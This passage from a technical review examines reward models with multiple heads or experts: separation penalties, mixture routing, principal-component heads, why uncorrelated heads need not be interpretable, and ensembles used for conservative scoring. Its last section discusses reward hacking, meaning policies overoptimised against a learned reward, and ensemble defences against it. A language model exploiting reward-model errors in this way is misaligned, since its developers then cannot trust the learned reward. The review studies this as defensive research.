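In the toy case, any weight above the threshold gives the same gap at the minimum of the loss, but gradient descent may not settle there, so $\lambda$ may still need tuning. With $\lambda = 100$ and a step size of 0.1, a gap just below 1 jumps to about 21 in one step, and the data loss then needs 29 steps to bring it back under 1. The margin stops the push only after the gap has crossed it. In Dizayee's results, both versions lost accuracy at a weight of 10 and diverged at 100, which shows that a hinge does not make large weights safe.

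A sweep over weights is therefore necessary, and its outcome can depend on the criterion. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) ran one in *PROMO* for an unlimited penalty on a four-legged robot. A single policy controls the robot and receives three priority weights, for following commands, stability and energy efficiency. To make the policy respond to these priority weights, training rewards the symmetric KL divergence between its action distributions under two sets of them, multiplied by the distance between the sets. The experiment separates the behaviours of one policy, not reward heads, but it illustrates the tuning problem.

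In the table, control is the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return achieved on it, averaged over the three objectives. Coverage measures how wide a range of good trade-offs the policy can reach. The evaluation figures are averages over three runs.

| Penalty weight | Training reward | Control | Falls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.8 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.56 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 26.8 | 0.88 | 7% | 0.55 |
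| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 26.6 | 0.78 | 7% | 0.74 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 26.9 | 0.79 | 8% | 0.66 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 26.8 | 0.86 | 11% | 0.59 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 26.5 | 0.48 | 13% | 0.85 |

The largest weight gave the widest coverage and by far the worst control. The policy could reach many trade-offs, but its behaviour no longer matched the requested priorities. Training reward barely changed, so a developer who watched only training reward would have missed the loss of control. At smaller weights, control and coverage vary without a clear trend, which suggests that differences between runs explain part of the variation. Mousa and colleagues chose $10^{-5}$ as a compromise between several criteria, although $10^{-6}$ gave better control and slightly fewer falls.

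They also tried a penalty with a built-in target. It compares the policy's internal representations under two sets of weights and penalises the squared deviation of their distance from a fixed multiple of the distance between the sets. This removes the reward for unlimited separation and requires little difference when the priorities are similar. Yet the results varied at least as erratically, with falls making up 7% at a penalty weight of $10^{-6}$, 18% at $3\times10^{-6}$ and 8% at $10^{-5}$. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a limit, because this penalty, unlike a hinge, also pulls representations together when they are too far apart, and it acts on internal representations instead of actions. The erratic results are still a reason to test a hinge between reward heads at several weights and with several random seeds, and to check held-out accuracy and disagreement between heads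 as well as the training loss.

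## Do separated heads have clearer meanings?

A separation penalty can make heads differ, but a developer who wants to read or edit the reward also needs differences that a person can name. In the most detailed experiment so far, a model trained with a correlation penalty had much more coherent experts than one trained without it. However, the penalty worked only in combination with two others, and simple algebra shows that uncorrelated heads can each measure a mixture of qualities.

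### A sparse mixture trained on Reddit comparisons

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues kept the data, the language model and the architecture fixed and varied only the training loss. A frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters supplies the features. The experts are linear heads on these features, and the router is a network with one hidden layer. To the usual mixture loss they add three penalties:

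$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} + \lambda_s\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[H(\pi(x))]}{\ln K} - \lambda_b\,\frac{H(\mathbb{E}_x[\pi(x)])}{\ln K} + \lambda_d\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2.$$

The entropy $H$ of the routing weights is 0 when one expert has all the weight and $\ln K$ when all $K$ experts share it equally, so the sparsity term, weighted by $\lambda_s$, is small when the router gives one expert nearly all the weight on each prompt. The balance term, weighted by $\lambda_b$, lowers the loss when all experts receive similar total weight over a batch. Together, the two terms favour a router that sends different prompts to different experts. The diversity term, weighted by $\lambda_d$, is the squared correlation between the experts' reward differences. It has no margin, so it penalises any nonzero correlation between two experts. The standard weights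 are $\lambda_s = 0.5$, $\lambda_b = 0.5$ and $\lambda_d = 2$.

The main test uses the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), in which the preferred response is the more popular of two replies to a Reddit post. Wang and colleagues grouped 16 forums into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained five experts on 36,000 pairs without showing the model these categories, and then gave each expert the most common category among the posts routed to it most strongly. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 most strongly routed test posts that belong to its category. Specialisation is its accuracy in that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts there. The results are averages over three runs:

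| Model | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Expert correlation | Categories found | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mixture, no penalties | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.594 | 67% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| *MiCRo* | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 42% | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.010 | 100% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

Without the penalties, the router gave every expert nearly the same weight on every post, and the experts were on average no more accurate in their assigned categories than the group as a whole. With the penalties, the experts covered all four categories and were on average 5.6 points more accurate than the group in their assigned categories. However, the model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to the level of a single head. Academic posts make up 41% of the test set, so an expert with the academic label would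 have a purity of about 41% even if its top posts were a random sample.

Specialisation is measured relative to the other experts, so an expert can score well because the others do badly. In one run, Wang and colleagues report that the cooking expert was right on 68.4% of cooking pairs and the professional expert on 49.6%, which is about chance. The router gave the professional expert only 1.2% of the weight on cooking posts, so the preference loss hardly affected its scores there. But the diversity term compares experts on all pairs in a batch, so an expert can lower its correlation with the others by scoring arbitrarily on prompts that the router sends elsewhere.

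The labels also failed to show which expert was best. The expert labelled "fiction" was the most accurate of the five on academic and professional posts as well as on fiction. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to this mismatch, since the router gave more weight to weaker experts on academic and professional posts. Only the cooking expert beat the single-head model in its own category, by 68.4% to 66.8%. (The sizes of these gaps are doubtful. The single-head model's accuracies by category imply 73.9% overall, but the paper's overall comparison implies 70.5%.)

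### What the diversity term adds

Wang and colleagues trained 27 models on the same data to separate the effects of the penalties, one for each combination of three values for the three penalty weights. The table shows nine of these models. Evenness is the entropy of the router's average weights, which is 1 if all experts receive equal total weight and 0 if one expert receives all of it.

| Sparsity | Balance | Diversity | Evenness | Correlation | Purity | Specialisation | Accuracy |
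|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.0 | 70.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 70.0% | 0.5 | 71.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.1 | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 75.2% | 4.7 | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.8 | 69.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 92.0% | 1.4 | 70.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.746 | 47.2% | 0.4 | 71.2% |
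| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.072 | 47.2% | 3.7 | 69.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.009 | 54.8% | 4.0 | 66.2% |

With sparsity and balance both at 0.5, raising the diversity weight from 0 to 2 increased purity from 43.2% to 85.6%. Without the diversity term, purity was close to what random posts would give. Sparse and balanced routing alone divided the posts among the experts, but not into recognisable categories.

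With the diversity term alone, at weight 2, the router collapsed. Collapse satisfies the loss easily because one expert can predict all the preferences while the others only have to be uncorrelated with it and with one another. The correlation was 0.003, lower than in any of the useful models.

A low correlation also did not ensure coherent routing when the router used all experts. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the correlation was 0.009, but the purity was only 54.8%. Wang and colleagues' standard model had nearly the same correlation, and its purity was 31 percentage points higher.

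A collapsed router has the highest purity in the grid, 92.0%, so a developer who tuned the penalties for purity alone would choose it. Purity ranks posts by routing weight, however small the weights are. An expert that receives a thousandth of the weight on cooking posts and even less on all others has a purity of 100% but almost no influence on any score.

Each combination in the grid was run only once, and purity varies a lot between runs. The model without penalties reached 74.4% purity here but averaged 60.8% over three runs in the main experiment. The 85.6% result is better supported, because three runs with the same weights averaged 84.8%. The diversity term's effect on specialisation is also more consistent. In the three settings with both sparse and balanced routing, specialisation was between 0.1 and 0.4 points without the term and between 3.3 and 5.8 points with it. Average accuracy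 in these settings fell from 71.3% to 68.3%.

Some large language models also use routers and experts in their internal layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in these experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary layers, and that the gap widens as routing becomes sparser. Sparse routing did not have this effect in the reward-model grid, plausibly because a language model learns from every word it predicts, whereas a reward model learns from one label per pair, which gives its experts little training signal to specialise.

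### Steering, human ratings and personalisation

If an expert's label is right, giving that expert more weight should change the model's preferences in a predictable way. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset (RPR), which gives each pair of responses two criteria, such as clarity and creativity, that favour opposite responses. They trained ten experts with the criterion written into the prompt and labelled each expert by the criteria of the prompts routed to it. They then removed the criterion from the prompts and raised the weight of the matching expert by hand.

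When the expert received all the weight, the model corrected more than 60% of the pairs it had gotten wrong without the expert. Averaged over four weights from 0.25 to 1, the sparse mixture corrected 4.2 points more of these errors than the best alternative, while reversing few correct answers. Randomly chosen experts also changed many preferences when given more weight, so part of the steering effect comes from experts being influential, and only the rest from the labels being right.

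For data without known categories, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe each expert based on the 20 prompts with the highest routing weights for that expert. A second model judged which of 200 test prompts matched the description. Fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the routing weights. The table compares mixtures of 20 experts trained with and without the penalties. The 700K dataset is a public collection of preference pairs, and LMArena contains votes from a website where people compare chatbots.

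| Data and frozen model | Fidelity, without | Fidelity, with | Specialisation, without | Specialisation, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700K, Llama 3B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
| 700K, Qwen 8B | 0.23 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| LMArena, Llama 3B | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 7.9 |

The penalties helped in all three settings, but the results on LMArena were only about half as strong. The sparse mixture's accuracy there was 60.2%, compared with 64.6% for a single head. All three settings used the same weights, and tuning them for LMArena might improve the results there.

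Most descriptions of the 700K experts name a kind of task, such as solving a competitive mathematics problem or summarising a text. Several are near-duplicates. Three experts handle requests for harmful or illegal help, and the routing weights of two of these have a correlation of 0.96. Three others handle requests for advice, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The diversity term cannot prevent this because it compares reward differences, not routing weights. Wang and colleagues suggest also penalising correlated routing. One description, software engineering, was wrong for its expert, which had a fidelity of −0.19, meaning that the router tended to give it more weight on prompts that did not match that description.

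Five annotators also rated a sample of five experts per model, scoring the coherence of their prompt groups and the quality of their descriptions from 1 to 5. The sparse mixture scored highest on both, but only the difference in coherence was statistically significant.

The largest gains came from personalisation. Wang and colleagues took the models trained on the 700K dataset, froze their experts and retrained only the router, with 50 examples for each of seven RPR criteria. The sparse mixture's accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, and the mixture without penalties rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points. Accuracy improved most on criteria where the original model was worst. On humour, for example, it rose from 30% to 81%. The mixture without penalties still did better on factual accuracy, at 89% against 84%.

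The advantage was smaller for simulated users whose tastes were weighted combinations of ten existing reward models. The sparse mixture improved by 2.5 points to 94.1%, while the mixture without penalties fell by 0.7 points to 92.7%. More than half of the sparse mixture's improvement made up for a lower starting point. On the RPR criteria, the sparse mixture trained on LMArena ended at 79.2%. HyRe, an ensemble method that reweights its members for each user, ended at 80.0% with the same training data.

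Wang and colleagues also trained language models with two of the adapted rewards. A language-model judge preferred their responses to those of models trained with the unadapted reward by 53% to 45.5% for creativity and by 52% to 44.5% for scientific rigour. With 200 test prompts, each gap is only about one standard error.

Successful personalisation shows that the experts provide useful directions to combine, but it doesn't show that their descriptions are accurate. For example, when the router adapted to "innovativeness", the expert that gained the most weight was described as handling questions with a factual error or an absurd premise. Wang and colleagues call such matches plausible, but this description is about the prompts the expert receives, while innovativeness is a quality of responses.

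### What routing reveals about an expert

In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues compared descriptions based on routing with ones based on contributions (routing weight times the size of the reward difference), using 20-expert models trained on Reddit data. A typical routing description was "Seeks baking advice or ideas", followed by examples such as recipes and techniques. One based on contributions was "Cooking questions answered with references to specific authoritative sources and links."

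The second kind is more useful for finding flaws in a reward model because it suggests that adding links could raise the score. Some contributions revealed preferences that no prompt could show, such as a preference for "blunt, sardonic humor" over polite replies.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same trained model. They selected each expert's top pairs by either routing weight or contribution, then compared the expert's accuracy on those pairs with the average of the other experts. The expert's advantage was 1.2 points on pairs selected by routing weight and 6.2 points on pairs selected by contribution. Selecting by the size of the reward difference alone gave an advantage of 6.6 points, but the expert then agreed with the full model on 86% of the pairs instead of 93%. Routing weight was a poor guide to where an expert was more accurate than the others, although this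 model's penalties applied to contributions, not routing.

Routing is sometimes more informative. For the earlier sparse mixture, whose sparsity and balance penalties act on the router, the advantage on the most strongly routed pairs varied greatly with the data and the number of experts. On Reddit, it was 5.1 points with 5 experts, 2.8 points with 10 and −0.4 points with 20. On the 700K data, it was 17.8 points with 20 experts. That dataset includes mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests, tasks whose good answers look very different. A model trained on contributions had an advantage of only 1.7 points there because its selected pairs were easy. The expert was right on 94% of them, and the other experts were right on about 93%.

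Descriptions based on contributions were also somewhat more reliable. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between a description and held-out pairs, they scored 0.42 on Reddit and 0.36 on the 700K data, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for the earlier sparse mixture. On the 700K data, three of the 20 experts received exactly the same description, adherence to a required output format. Wang and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee that experts correspond to clean or meaningful dimensions of preference.

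Their ablation also gives mixed evidence on whether sparsity makes experts meaningful. Removing the sparsity penalty while keeping the other two raised the experts' advantage from 6.2 to 12.6 points and slightly improved the model's accuracy. According to Wang and colleagues, sparsity made individual experts more coherent but also encouraged the model to rely on one dominant expert.

### A circle of uncorrelated heads

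In the invented example, the mixed heads $1.2\,c + 0.6\,l$ and $-0.2\,c + 0.4\,l$ are uncorrelated and sum to the annotators' total reward, $c + l$. They belong to an infinite family of such pairs. If the first of two linear heads is $r_1 = a\,c + b\,l$, the second must be $r_2 = (1-a)\,c + (1-b)\,l$ for the sum to be right. Because the differences in correctness and length are uncorrelated with variance one, the covariance of the heads' reward differences is

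$$a(1-a) + b(1-b).$$

The heads are uncorrelated when this is zero. Completing the squares gives

$$\Big(a-\tfrac12\Big)^2 + \Big(b-\tfrac12\Big)^2 = \tfrac12,$$

which is a circle with centre $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and radius $1/\sqrt2$. Its points are

$$a = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cos\theta, \qquad b = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\sin\theta.$$

The pure correctness head and pure length head lie on this circle, at $\theta = -45°$. At $\theta = 90°$, the heads are

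$$r_1 = 0.5\,c + 1.207\,l, \qquad r_2 = 0.5\,c - 0.207\,l.$$

Every angle gives the correct total, and the heads have zero correlation except at $\theta = 45°$ and $\theta = 225°$, where one head is zero and the correlation is undefined. Neither the preference loss nor the diversity penalty favours the pure heads over any other pair on the circle. Weight decay doesn't favour them either, because the sum of squared weights is 2 everywhere on the circle.

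The mixed heads are easy to mistake for pure ones. If the differences are normally distributed, $r_1$ ranks 87.5% of pairs the same way length does, and $r_2$ agrees with correctness equally often. A developer who inspected a few dozen examples might well name the heads "length" and "correctness". Deleting the "length" head would remove half of the reward for correctness and leave a small penalty on length.

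The freedom is much greater with more heads and features. Ten linear heads with 2,048 weights each have 18,432 degrees of freedom that the labels do not determine, and requiring all 45 pairs of heads to be uncorrelated removes only 45 of them.

A diversity margin does not reduce this freedom. A penalty that allows squared correlation up to some limit permits every pair on the circle and others nearby. A margin on a measure such as the mean squared gap can exclude some splits, but it does so regardless of whether their heads are nameable.

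The derivation applies to weighted sums with constant weights. With sparse routing, each expert must instead predict the labels on its own prompts with little help from the others. Even so, if the annotators judge every topic by $c + l$, every way of dividing the prompts among experts fits equally well, provided that each expert's score is $c + l$ on the prompts it receives. The experts can satisfy the diversity penalty by differing on prompts they do not receive. Their specialisation then reflects how the prompts were divided rather than any difference in what people want.

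### What else could fix the meaning?

Researchers who study image models met the same problem earlier, when they tried to learn representations in which each number tracks one factor behind an image, such as an object's position or colour, without labels for those factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible in general.

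Their theorem states that, for two or more independent factors $z$ with a joint probability density, there are infinitely many invertible transformations $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. A model with the factors $z$ and a model with the factors $f(z)$ can therefore produce identical data. A learned representation that separates the factors of one model mixes those of the other, and no amount of data shows which model is right.

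For independent normal factors with equal variance, $f$ can be a simple rotation, and the circle of reward heads is an example. Each pair of heads on the circle comes from rotating the correctness and length axes together and projecting the total reward onto them. The pair at $\theta = 90°$ corresponds to a rotation of 22.5°. The theorem concerns data without labels, whereas reward models have preference labels, but these labels determine only the total reward, so they do not remove the rotation.

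The theorem does not rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for any structure that real data may have, and that some models may naturally reach the right solution. The theorem does mean that a method needs an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that favours some solutions over others, and that this bias must suit the data.

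In the invented example, penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares would be such a bias. The sum of absolute weights is 2 for the pure heads and 2.41 for the heads at $\theta = 90°$. It is also 2 when one head produces the whole reward, so the model would still need something to keep both heads in use. More importantly, the penalty works only because correctness and length are themselves the input features. If each feature of the language model mixed the two, the same penalty would favour mixed heads.

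One could also require full statistical independence instead of zero correlation. Locatello and colleagues note that independent components are identifiable in the linear case when their distributions are not normal. But qualities such as correctness and length are rarely independent in real responses.

Sparse routing is also an inductive bias that suits the Reddit data well. Posts about cooking, law and comic books use different words, so a router can easily tell them apart, and different readers vote on them. Qualities such as honesty and politeness do not divide prompts in this way, so recovering forum categories well is weak evidence that the same penalties would separate these qualities.

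Locatello and colleagues showed that a single training run can be misleading. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, each with a penalty meant to separate the factors. The penalties mostly did what their formulas specified, such as making sampled representations less correlated. But the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the true factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

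Choosing a good model without knowing the true factors was also difficult. Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that scored best on one dataset and measure, then compared a new run using those settings with a randomly chosen model on a different dataset and measure. The new run did at least as well in only 55% of cases. A developer of reward heads has the same problem, because they cannot tell from the preference loss or the correlation between heads which run has the more meaningful heads.

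### Perpendicular heads from principal components

Instead of training heads and penalising their similarity, a developer can construct heads that are uncorrelated from the outset. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, call the result Decomposed Reward Models. For each preference pair, they compute the feature difference $\delta = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$. They then find the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$ and use each eigenvector as a reward head:

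$$\Sigma w_k = \nu_k w_k.$$

The eigenvalue $\nu_k$ is the variance of head $k$'s reward differences. Eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular, so $w_i^\top w_j = 0$. The heads' reward differences are also uncorrelated, because $w_i^\top \Sigma w_j = \nu_j w_i^\top w_j = 0$. These heads therefore have the ideal value on both the cosine and correlation measures without any training.

The labels have no effect on this matrix. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a pair changes $\delta$ to $-\delta$, which leaves $\delta\delta^\top$ the same. (Subtracting the average difference first would make the matrix depend on the labels, but only through that average.) The heads describe the main ways in which responses differ, whether or not people care about those differences, and the sign of each head is arbitrary.

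Luo and colleagues argue that the eigenvectors approximate preference directions. They expand the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss for small rewards to get $\Sigma w = (2\lambda/\kappa)\,w$, where $\lambda > 0$ is the strength of weight decay and $\kappa$ is a constant they leave unspecified. But the expansion is $1 - \sigma(u) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 u$, so $\kappa = -\tfrac14$. Any nonzero solution would then need a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have, so the only solution is $w = 0$. The support for these heads therefore has to come from the experiments.

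Luo and colleagues tested each of the 100 heads with the largest variance on criteria from the RPR dataset. With features from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the best head for humour was right on 96% of pairs, compared with 69% for a single trained head. For user-friendliness, the best head reached 80%, compared with 51%. Choosing the best of 100 heads on the test pairs inflates these figures, but the best of 100 heads with random outputs would reach only about 64% on 80 pairs, far below the 96% for humour.

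Still, the heads did not match the criteria one to one. The best head for humour was also one of the two best for user-friendliness, and another head was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each head measures, and they warn that their method does not control this.

They then combined the 100 heads for each criterion, using five labelled pairs to decide how much weight each head should get. Their comparison included heads with random weights, which have no intended meaning at all. The table shows the average accuracy over five RPR criteria, with features from two reward models:

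| Heads | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained head, not adapted | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Ensemble of trained heads | 72.1% | 83.2% |
| Random heads, uniform weights | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random heads, normal weights | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Principal components did best in both cases, but on the smaller model, random heads with uniform weights achieved 13.4 of the 18.6 points that principal components gained over the single head. The trained ensemble gained almost nothing, as expected if its heads were nearly alike. A set of heads can therefore be very useful for personalisation even when no single head has a clear meaning. This is a reason not to treat the sparse mixture's personalisation results as evidence about its labels.

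### When only the combined direction has a meaning

Some models make the ambiguity explicit. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give every user $u$ a personal combination of $K$ shared heads. The columns of a matrix $V$ hold the heads' weights, and the reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u),$$

where $\bar w$ is common to all users and $\delta_u$ is the user's deviation from it. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $V$ with $VR$ and both sets of weights with $R^{-1}\bar w$ and $R^{-1}\delta_u$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss and its penalties are unchanged too, since they depend only on $V\bar w$ and $V\delta_u$.

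The data can therefore determine the shared direction $V\bar w$ and each user's direction $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$, but not the individual heads. A suitable $R$ can make a head more or less similar to a named concept without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that statistics about individual columns of $V$ have no meaning, and they interpret only the combined directions. Requiring the heads to be uncorrelated would not change this, because $R$ could still rotate them as on the circle.

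The first test of the method used 60 simulated users with known tastes. The users gave opposite labels to 37% of the distinct response pairs, so no single reward could predict all their labels. In one run, each user's own direction predicted 91% of held-out choices, while one direction shared by everyone predicted 52%. Good predictions did not guarantee that the method had found the right direction, since in a related test only about half of the recovered directions were closer to the right user's true direction than to another user's.

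On real data, the personal directions added nothing measurable. Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets that record who gave each label: PRISM, with 1,029 users, and Community Alignment, from which they took 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. On Community Alignment, the shared direction predicted held-out choices 3 points better than the original reward model, and adding the personal directions changed accuracy by −0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19).

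To check whether PRISM had too few labels per user, they planted an artificial conflict between two groups of users in its data. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method could therefore detect a strong, simple difference in taste with that amount of data, but weaker or more complicated differences may still exist.

The study also found heads with nearly perpendicular weights and similar scores. The shared direction and the original model's reward head had a cosine of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment, but their scores correlated at 0.63 and 0.75.

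Errors in the data can also cause head collapse. LoRe is an earlier method with shared heads and personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues found that the preprocessing in its released code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks. Every head converged on this formatting difference, and held-out accuracy was about 98%. After they corrected the error, accuracy fell to about 59% and the heads no longer collapsed. A separation penalty might have hidden the collapse without removing its cause.

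A direction can be hard to name even when the data determine it. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write contrasting responses for concepts such as confidence and formatting, then averaged the feature differences to get a direction for each concept. They measured the cosine between each concept's direction and the shared direction. Seven of the eleven concepts were more closely aligned with the shared direction than random directions would be, but the cosines were mostly between 0.03 and 0.08 in absolute value.

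The concept directions changed when a different language model wrote the contrasting responses from the same instructions. Across the six concepts compared, the average cosine between the two versions was 0.67, although the two halves of each version's examples gave consistent directions. For "repetition", the cosine was −0.25, so the two versions pointed in partly opposite directions, even though both sets of examples looked correct. Whether the shared direction appears to favour or oppose repetition can therefore depend on which language model wrote the examples.

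## Do separated heads make the learned reward more robust?

A learned reward is robust if it still scores responses accurately when a language model is optimised against it, or when the responses are unlike its training data. Separated heads could help in three ways. Disagreement between them could indicate that a score is unreliable. If one head captures an unwanted attribute such as length, a developer could discard it. And if the training data are ambiguous, different heads could learn different interpretations, one of which may remain accurate in new situations.

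Experiments with language models support penalising disagreement and discarding a length head, but neither result clearly depends on a penalty between heads. The evidence for learning several interpretations comes mostly from image classification, where success depends heavily on the choice of data.

### Scoring conservatively when heads disagree

RLHF pushes a language model towards the responses that the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates by mistake. Conservative scoring lowers the reward of responses on which the heads disagree. One rule subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the heads' standard deviation $s$ from their mean $\bar r$, and another takes the lowest score:

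$$r_{\text{penalised}} = \bar r - \beta s, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_k r_k.$$

Suppose three heads score one response 1.8, 2 and 2.2, and another 1, 3 and 5. The second response ranks higher by the mean, 3 to 2. With $\beta = 1$, the first ranks higher under both conservative rules, 1.8 to 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the minimum of three heads is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of ten heads is 1.54 below it, so adding heads makes the minimum more conservative. Using the minimum also requires centred scores. If one head scores every response 10 lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum, and the other heads have no effect.

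In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters against a single reward model, against the minimum of three separate reward models, and against the minimum of three linear heads on one shared network. A larger reward model, called the gold model, stood in for human judgement. With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during training, a form of reward hacking called overoptimisation. The three heads reduced overoptimisation about as well as the three separate models did, with much less memory and training time.

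Ahmed and colleagues used no separation penalty and relied on different starting points to keep the heads apart. Linear heads on shared features have the same optimum, so once trained they should disagree little on the training pairs. If the three heads were identical, their minimum score would equal the score from a single head. Either the heads still disagreed somewhat on the new responses, or another difference in training produced the benefit.

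Adding more heads may not help. Thomas Coste and colleagues showed in 2023 that reward-model ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Ahmed and colleagues chose three heads because Coste's group found no gain from a fourth or fifth member. According to the same account, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked no better than taking the minimum.

### Errors that all heads share

Conservative scoring cannot detect an error that every head makes. If all heads overrate confident-sounding answers by 2 points, their standard deviation is zero and the penalty has no effect.

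Errors that heads only partly share cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose each of $K$ heads has an error with standard deviation 1, and the errors of any two heads have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}, \qquad \text{expected variance between heads} = 1-\rho.$$

With five heads and $\rho = 0.8$, the mean is typically off by 0.92, but the heads differ from one another by only about 0.45. With $\rho = 0.2$, the mean is typically off by 0.6 and the heads differ by about 0.89. Less correlated errors therefore make the mean more accurate and disagreement easier to see.

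A separation penalty may add independent noise to each head without reducing the error they share. If $\rho = 0.8$ initially, adding noise with a variance of 0.8 to each head raises the typical difference between heads from 0.45 to 1, and the mean's error also becomes 1. The spread now has the right average size, but it is no larger for overrated responses than for others, so it cannot help identify them. Separation helps conservative scoring only if the heads disagree more on responses they overrate.

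Optimisation adds to the difficulty because a language model trained against a conservative score moves away from responses on which the heads disagree and towards responses that all of them overrate. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues described such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensembles were more effective when each member had its own pretraining run with a different random seed, but this takes far more compute than adding heads to one pretrained model.

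Even when heads disagree, their disagreement may be a poor predictor of their errors. Ahmed and colleagues report that *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* found only a weak relation between disagreement and error for heads on a shared network. They suggest that the relation may be stronger for open-ended questions than for the summaries in that study.

### Maximising the nuclear norm

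*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, by Zhai and colleagues, presents a method intended to make disagreement among the members of a reward ensemble more useful. The ensemble uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights $W$ and adds to them the product of two small trainable matrices, $B_nA_n$. Each ensemble member $n$ has its own pair of matrices, so five members require far fewer trainable weights than five complete models.

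To measure diversity, Zhai and colleagues stack the matrices $A_1, \dots, A_N$ on top of one another. If each has $r$ independent rows and all are identical, the stacked matrix has rank $r$. If all rows are independent of one another, its rank is $Nr$. Rank is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The training objective rewards a high value of

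$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}},$$

where $s_i$ are the singular values and the denominator prevents the ratio from growing when all weights grow.

For two members with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows point in the same or opposite directions, 1.37 if they are at an angle of 60°, and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The term therefore favours perpendicular rows, and its push weakens as the rows become closer to perpendicular. However, LoRA starts with random values in $A_n$, and random rows with thousands of entries are already nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.016. So the term can mainly stop rows from becoming aligned during training.

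The preference loss in the paper's formula uses the average of the members' scores, so the members can differ in ways that cancel out, even on the training pairs. Such differences don't indicate how reliable the average is.

The reward-model experiment compares full fine-tuning, a five-member LoRA ensemble, and the same ensemble with the nuclear-norm term added. The OPT model has about 350 million parameters and scores summaries, and the Llama 2 model has 7 billion and scores answers to questions. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

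| Training method | OPT: accuracy | OPT: calibration error | Llama 2: accuracy | Llama 2: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 0.485 | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| LoRA ensemble with nuclear-norm term | 69.7% | 0.481 | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The term improved accuracy by 1 point on Llama 2 and made no difference on OPT. The calibration figures are hard to interpret because a model with 70% accuracy that always gave a probability of 50% would have a calibration error of only 0.2.

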